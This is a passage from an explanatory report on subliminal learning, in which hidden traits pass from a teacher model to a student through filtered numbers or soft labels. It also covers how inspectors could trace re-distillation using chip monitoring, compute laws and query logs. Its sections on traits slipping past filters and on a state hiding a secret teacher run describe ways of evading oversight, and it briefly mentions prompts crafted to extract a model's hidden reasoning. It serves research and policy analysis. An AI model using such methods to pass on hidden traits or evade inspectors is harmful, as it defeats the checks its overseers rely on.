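For example, let the output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both models starting at weights (2, 1). The input (1, 0) stands for the question about owls, and both models initially output 2 on it. Fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights to (3, 1), which raises its output to 3. On the unrelated input (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 4 and the student 3. Training the student to match the teacher on this input raises both of its weights equally, to (2.5, 1.5). The student's output on the owl question rises to 2.5, although that question was not in its training data.

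When teacher and student start from different weights, their outputs also differ for reasons unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues show that the student's training step is then, to a first approximation, the same as if the teacher had never acquired the trait. The part of the step that depends on the trait is no longer a square, so it can move the student toward the trait or away from it. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such models, but it does not rule out transfer between them.

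The language-model experiments used many training steps and filtered text, so the theorem does not cover them either. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the two directions stay aligned over many steps in a small image classifier.

That classifier comes from another experiment in the *Nature* study. Cloud and colleagues built a network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and 50 extra outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher on digit images using only the ten regular outputs. They then trained a student, which started from the same random weights as the teacher, to match the teacher's 50 extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognized digits with high accuracy, although it had trained on no digits and no labels.

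A student with different random starting weights did not learn to recognize digits this way. It partly succeeded if the researchers first trained it to match the extra outputs of the teacher's starting network. In a version with only three extra outputs, its accuracy leveled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing. Differences in the networks' design mattered much less than whether their behavior matched at the start.

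### The dispute over the mechanism

Cloud and colleagues still considered the mechanism unclear when *Nature* published their study, according to Nature Asia. Two papers from June 2026 proposed explanations.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal signals, pushes its behavior in a particular direction. They calculated the teacher's vector as

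$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)],$$

where $h$ stands for the internal signals and the average runs over many prompts $x$. Training on the teacher's numbers produced a similar shift in the student. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait.

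The vectors also helped predict which preferences would transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to an untrained Qwen model never made it name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

This account would explain why the effect is mostly specific to one model. A direction that represents owls also affects which numbers a model chooses, and this side effect differs between models. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a steered Qwen model had written. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a different reason for this limit. In its account, the teacher is essentially a random network while it writes the data, so a student needs nearly the same internal structure as the teacher to connect the distorted numbers with the bias that caused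 them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to the training method. LoRA uses less compute and memory than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. As the researchers raised the rank, the effect first grew and then shrank. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

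The effect could also depend on the test prompt. After one student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training examples. Without that instruction, it named them in 13%, slightly more than the 9% measured before training.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in October that traits can transfer without LoRA. They used Pythia-160M, a public model with 160 million parameters. When they trained all the weights with AdamW, a common optimizer that scales each weight's adjustments separately, they found no transfer at any of eight learning rates. With plain gradient descent, which uses one learning rate for every weight, preferences for dogs and lions transferred, though less strongly than with LoRA. This contradicts Blank and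 colleagues' claim that the effect requires an optimizer like AdamW. However, the students that acquired these preferences became considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The effect is therefore more than a LoRA artifact, but in these language-model experiments it was weakest under full training. The full-training results matter most for re-distillation, because a student that starts from random weights has to train all of them.

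### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested which properties teacher and student need to share. They used versions of Pythia that differ in random starting weights, pretraining data order, or both. They trained each teacher to prefer an animal and had it write number lists, then trained students on these lists with many combinations of settings. Control students trained on numbers from the same base model without the preference.

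The main measure is the number of exceedances. A run is an exceedance if its student gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student for the same pair of base models gives that animal. For example, if the controls for one pair give "dog" probabilities of up to 3%, a run whose student gives it 4% is an exceedance, but a run at 2.9% is not, even if most controls are near 1%.

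The researchers randomly reassigned the control labels 20,000 times to see how many exceedances chance could produce. The third column below gives the share of exceedances that only 5% of these shuffles surpassed, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Upper range expected by chance | Median gain among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 4.3% | 35.3 points |
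| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 3.2% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 4.4% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 2.2% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 4.2% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 4.1% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, data order, size or design. In a similar test with OLMo models, preferences also passed between models with different starting weights and different pretraining text.

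But the last column covers only the successful runs. In the fourth row, 81% of students did not beat the best control, and half of the rest gained less than one percentage point. A few gained far more, up to 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

This helps explain why Tang and colleagues found an effect where Cloud and colleagues did not. Cloud and colleagues averaged a small number of runs for each pair of models, whereas Tang and colleagues searched thousands of runs for unusually high results. The first method could easily miss a weak effect that appears only with some settings, and the second could easily find it.

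*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a wide range of subjects. Such prompts are closer to real distillation than number lists are. But prose can express far more than numbers can, so some of this transfer may come from meaningful hints that the filters missed.

In some cases, number frequencies alone carry much of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in same-model Pythia tests, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in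 others.

### When the student receives the teacher's probabilities

Soft labels produced much more consistent transfer. To test them, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for an animal, such as bears, by training them on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. Each student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The researchers excluded continuations that mentioned the target animal or related words.

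Every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not the models shared starting weights or data order. Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. In another test with models of different sizes and families, the preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs.

Most of the transfer in these results was not really hidden, so they are weak evidence that hidden traits pass easily between unrelated models. The biased teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. The student could therefore learn the preference from the probabilities, even though the text never mentioned bears.

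The researchers checked this by removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. They used a version of soft-label distillation that keeps only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. Transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Some related words may still have been in the loss, so the remaining transfer may have come from them.

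A company that re-distills its own model with soft labels therefore could not keep a trait out of the student by filtering the text alone. Saving only the teacher's most likely tokens would not necessarily help, since transfer in the same-model test was strongest when the researchers kept 5 to 30 of them.

### What to expect from a freshly initialized student

The theorem does not cover a student with new random weights. It also covers only a teacher one small training step from its starting point, and a finished teacher is much further away. The digit classifier experiment is the closest test of such a student, and a different random start prevented the transfer. Tang and colleagues' results make some transfer in language models plausible, but all their students had at least some ordinary pretraining before distillation.

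Tests on partly trained models suggest that a fresh student would not pick up its teacher's traits at first. With soft labels, Pythia models that had completed 2,000 of their 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from teachers made from much later versions. By 4,000 steps, students could acquire the teacher's preference. In the number experiments, transfer between copies of the same partly trained model stayed weak until much later in pretraining, then rose sharply. A fresh student might start to pick up traits once it had learned enough language, but it would have learned that language from the teacher, and nobody has tested whether this matters.

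Hidden transfer is more likely if a developer starts the student from the teacher's original random weights instead of generating new ones. The digit students that succeeded started this way, and the second row of the table suggests that it also helps transfer in language models.

An inspector with both models' weights could check whether they started from the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that three published Pythia models, supposedly with different starting weights, had trained from the same ones. The evidence was in the embedding matrix's rows for unused tokens. Training shrinks these rows but hardly changes their direction, so they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as early in training.

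A developer could also distill in two stages, first from an early version of the teacher and then from the finished one. After the first stage, the student would behave much like the early teacher, which is roughly the condition that allowed partial transfer between different digit classifiers. Cloud and colleagues suggest that matching models this way could make subliminal learning possible, and they note that developers commonly train one model to imitate another. They also warn that distilling into a randomly initialized student might not remove unwanted properties if the student and teacher share a similar base. The experiments on suppressed Korean and arithmetic described earlier did not test for subliminal traits.

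In most re-distillations, hidden transfer would be hard to distinguish from ordinary learning from examples, because most of the teacher's common habits will be visible in the training data. It would matter mainly for traits the developer had tried to filter out, such as giving harmful answers.

### What an inspector could infer from a shared trait

Suppose an inspector finds that a company's old and new models both have an odd fondness for owls. The inspector cannot tell from this alone whether the new model learned the trait from number lists the old model generated, from the old model's ordinary conversations, or from human-written text used to train both.

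The trait a student picks up may not match its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colors, animals and cities, and measured how much the student's probability rose for each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer rose proportionally more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". Every student started from the same model as its teacher, so the traits may match even less closely when the models differ.

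*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that most experiments use teachers that like the chosen animal, so the results don't show whether a student acquires the preference or only becomes more likely to mention the animal. An inspector therefore could not safely conclude from a student's frequent references to owls that its teacher liked them.

Tang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the evidence could be at best. For copies of the same model, 97% of runs beat every control, compared with about 4% at the upper end of what is expected by chance, so this result is more than 20 times as likely with a biased teacher as without one. For models with different starting weights and data orders, the corresponding figures are 19% and 2%, a ratio of about 9. In this second case, failing to find the trait would multiply the odds that the teacher was biased by only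 about 0.8.

Even the ratio of 9 applies only if the inspector knows which trait to look for. An inspector who tested 100 traits could expect about two false positives at the same false-positive rate. The inspector would also need control students trained the same way as the suspect. Tang and colleagues had up to 56 controls for each pair of models, but for a freshly initialized student, each control would require another full pretraining run.

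Even a confirmed trait would be almost no evidence of how much compute the teacher's training took. Cloud and colleagues made their teacher prefer owls with a short instruction and no additional training. Tang and colleagues' number teachers learned their preferences from 50 short sentences, after a pretraining run of up to 143,000 steps. The same preference could come from a small model or from one trained with a million times as much compute.

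An inspector can learn almost as little about the teacher's data from the trait. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label tests, putting the sentences about bears at the start of each document instead of the end left the teacher about as biased but greatly reduced the bias the student acquired. The gap appeared with both 500 and 8,000 documents, so an inspector could not infer from the strength of a student's preference how much text had produced it.

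## Compute records and query logs as evidence outside the model

From records made during the teacher's training, an inspector could learn how much compute it used and when it took place, which the inspector cannot learn from the finished student. Monitoring AI chips could provide such records, but most of the technology is not ready. Logs of the questions people send to AI models already exist, and in 2026 Anthropic relied on activity on its own service when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Such logs help little when the same company or state owns both the teacher and the student.

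### How chip monitoring would document a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs. It has three parts:

- AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints.
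- Governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The inspector examines a random sample of chips. For each saved copy of the weights, the developer must produce a matching transcript, and the two sides check that retraining from it would lead to the same weights. If a run used a fraction $f$ of the chips and the inspector samples $n$ of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one chip from the run is about

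$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

Suppose a data center has 20,000 chips, and a developer uses 970 of them for the 100-billion-parameter student in the earlier cost example. A sample of 100 chips would include at least one from this run about 99% of the time. For the smaller student, which needed 320 chips, the chance would be about 80%. These figures assume that every chip saved a copy during the run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build on this idea. Under their plan, organizations would declare their large clusters of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check that declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there were no undeclared clusters.

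To check a declared training run, inspectors would pick random pairs of neighboring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. Since a developer might invent a training history afterward, inspectors would also look for signs that the history is real. For example, the starting weights should be verifiably random, each checkpoint should show memorization of the data it had just trained on, and performance should improve along the usual curve.

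Inspectors also need to know whether the declared work explains all the computing that took place. One of Baker and colleagues' methods uses the formula

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per hour} \times \text{utilization}},$$

where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. In the earlier example, training the 10-billion-parameter student took 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and running its teacher brought the total to 5.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. At the efficiency of the Apertus project's 70-billion-parameter run, each chip completes about 7.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per hour. If the developer declared only the student's training, that would explain about 158,000 of the 684,000 chip-hours. The developer would have to account for the other 526,000.

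The weak point of compute records is utilization, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1% to around 90%. A small amount of undeclared work could fit within the margin of error.

None of this is ready for use against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they review need years of research, although physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort.

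### Where a teacher would show up in the records

Whether a transcript reveals the teacher depends on the type of distillation. With soft labels, the training targets are the teacher's probabilities, so an inspector cannot repeat any part of the run unless the developer hands over the saved probabilities or provides access to the teacher. With hard labels, the inspector needs only the text. They could repeat the run exactly and confirm that it started from random weights without learning that another model wrote the text.

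The inspector would therefore need to know where the text came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers trace a random sample of their data to its source. For ordinary text, the source might be a position in a public dataset or the company that supplied it. For synthetic data, the developer would provide the program that generated it, which for a distilled student would include the teacher. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with these sources too, so inspectors might need to audit the generating program.

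They also propose that any model used for large-scale inference should have a declared training history. A teacher that writes or scores trillions of tokens for a student is doing inference, so this rule could let an inspector trace the student back to the teacher's transcript and add the compute from both runs. Without such a rule, an inspector could accurately record the student's run using the properties that Shavit lists as targets for monitoring (total compute, data, settings and benchmark performance) and still miss the teacher's run.

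Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone could track everything large models generate, and they suggest another check on declared data. An inspector could train a model on a random portion of the data with a well-known public method. If the model was surprisingly capable, the data would be a more likely explanation than a secret algorithm. That would justify asking who or what wrote the text, though it would not identify a teacher.

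Re-distillation runs may also be too small to be monitored. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. The plan would cover the original teacher in the cost example, which used 3,600 chips for 90 days, but neither of the short student runs, even with the compute for running the teacher included. Missing the re-distillation is acceptable if the inspector mainly wants the history of the teacher's training run, but it is a serious gap if that run took place before monitoring began.

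### How laws count a distilled model

New York's RAISE Act shows how easily a legal definition can leave out a teacher. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the original version defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and those distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The alert describes distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so the distillation clause might not have covered a student as large as its teacher.

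New York's amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no distillation clause. According to Cooley, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The amending bill on the New York State Senate website likewise refers to the computing power used to train the model. A new model with random starting weights is not obviously a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's compute probably does not count toward the new model's total. California's definition is nearly identical.

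PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers in the EU must count the compute used for synthetic data generation as well as for pretraining and fine-tuning. The European Commission exempts the compute that trained a teacher, and its rule on synthetic data applies to data that is not public.

However, the law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for distilled and quantized versions. This makes sense for quantization, which stores a model's existing weights less precisely. It is harder to reconcile with the Commission's exemption when a distilled student reuses none of the teacher's weights.

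The choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 300 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 20 trillion tokens of private text, and the company trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on that text.

| What counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above New York's 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
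| Student's training and text generation | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.62 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes | Yes |

The middle row follows the Commission's rule, so the EU would presume that the student poses systemic risk. New York's definition probably wouldn't cover the student, even if the state counted text generation. New York's original clause would have covered it. At the chip efficiency used above and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the teacher's training would cost about $380 million and the student's about $16 million, both well over the old limits.

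If the company used soft labels on existing text, it could argue that it generated no synthetic data. According to PPC Land, the Commission's broader principle is to count compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. Running the teacher seems to qualify, since its probabilities determine every change. A regulator needs the developer's records to apply any such rule, because the student's weights do not show which row of the table is correct.

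### What query logs showed in 2026

The February 2026 accusations against Chinese developers are the best public test of query logs so far. *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, reviews the evidence. Anthropic reported that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, in addition to the 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax mentioned earlier. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

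Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to extract a model's reasoning. It did not name a company.

CNAS groups the signals available to a company that runs a model into four kinds:

- the prompts and answers themselves
- identity details, such as email addresses and payment methods
- network details, such as where a request came from
- behavior over time, such as many accounts sending prompts built from the same template

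None of these requires access to the suspected student, and they can reveal distillation before the student is finished. They are also harder to attribute to ordinary web data than a model's claim to be Claude. But they show only that someone collected the answers. To show that a developer trained on them, an investigator would still need the developer's records or a behavioral test. The logs could supply the questions that some of these tests require.

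A campaign is hard to attribute because one company rarely sees all of it. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Other services split a customer's requests among several companies or mix them with unrelated traffic. A developer may then see suspicious prompts without knowing who sent them.

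CNAS therefore recommends that US companies share warning signs through an industry forum, possibly the existing Frontier Model Forum. Members could exchange hashes (short codes calculated from the data) instead of customers' prompts. Matching hashes at two companies would suggest a common campaign. CNAS also wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that this sharing is legal, and the National Security Agency to help identify the people behind anonymous accounts. It also proposes sanctions on the resellers and, if they continue, on Chinese AI developers.

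### How much the exchanges explain

Even if the accusations are correct, it is unclear how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS points out that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

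But the three companies collected unequal shares. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives Anthropic's count of exchanges for each. The last column shows Lambert's estimate divided in proportion to these counts, assuming that the average exchange was equally long for all three.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
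|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.6 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 31 to 82 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 118 to 314 billion |

On this estimate, DeepSeek collected fewer tokens than R1's fine-tuning used. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek's models are still among the most powerful in China, and asks how much distillation contributes. The figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic found, so the real totals could be higher, but MiniMax's share is at most about a sixth of the 2 trillion tokens in the cost example. The exchanges look more suited to improving a pretrained model than to providing enough text to train a new one from scratch.

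CNAS argues that well-funded companies would not go to such trouble without a benefit, but agrees that outsiders cannot measure the benefit directly. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores do not settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, which is consistent with distillation but also with a decision to concentrate on economically useful skills.

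Lambert's *The distillation panic*, in Interconnects, adds that the path from one model to another may have several steps. A developer might use GPT to create examples for training a small model to convert PDFs into clean text, run the small model on a large collection of PDFs, and then train a third model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT. A log of GPT queries would record the first step but not the other two.

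Lambert also objects to the term "distillation attacks" and says the problem is what some Chinese developers did to gain access, such as faking identities and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning. Distillation itself is standard practice. Elon Musk acknowledged in his court case with OpenAI that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft. Copyright does not fit because distillation copies no code and an AI system cannot be an author. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. Breaking the terms of service is generally not a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but using false accounts to return after a company has blocked access might be. Account records would be the best evidence in such a case, and similarity between the two models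 would add little.

US officials have also focused on access by foreign companies. According to CNAS, the White House issued a memorandum in April 2026 describing "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models and promised to help companies defend themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the same month.

### When teacher and student have the same owner

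Anthropic had evidence because the accused companies sent their queries to its service. A company that re-distills its own model has only internal logs and can choose what to store in them. The same is true of a state that owns both models, so outside evidence of re-distillation depends on how much of the state's computing others have monitored.

| Teacher and student | Outside query log | What chip records could show |
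|---|---|---|
| Different owners | Possible | The student's run |
| Same owner, both runs monitored | None | Both runs |
| Same owner, only the student's run monitored | None | The student's run, with the source of its text unconfirmed |
| Same owner, neither run monitored | None | At most, chips missing from the inventory |

The third row is the hardest to resolve. Suppose a state trained a teacher in secret and later trained a student on the teacher's text in a declared data center. The student's transcript could be completely accurate and pass every test that involves repeating the run. The inspector would have to notice that the state could not explain where the text came from.

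A search for the secret data center might fail. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 advanced chips, which needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Several such clusters could work together on one training run, though one cluster would be enough to train the original teacher in the cost example.

They therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, since fewer than 20 factories make them. This would work best for future teachers, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by the time Shavit wrote in 2023, many without the security features the plan requires. Shavit's inspections would also look back only a few months, so they could not document a teacher trained years earlier unless someone had inspected its run at the time or preserved its records.

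Witnesses may be able to supply information missing from chip records. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. These approaches need little new technology and can apply to past events, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal those people are. Training the teacher would usually involve more people than re-distilling it, so an inspector might be more likely to find a witness to the original training than to the re-distillation.
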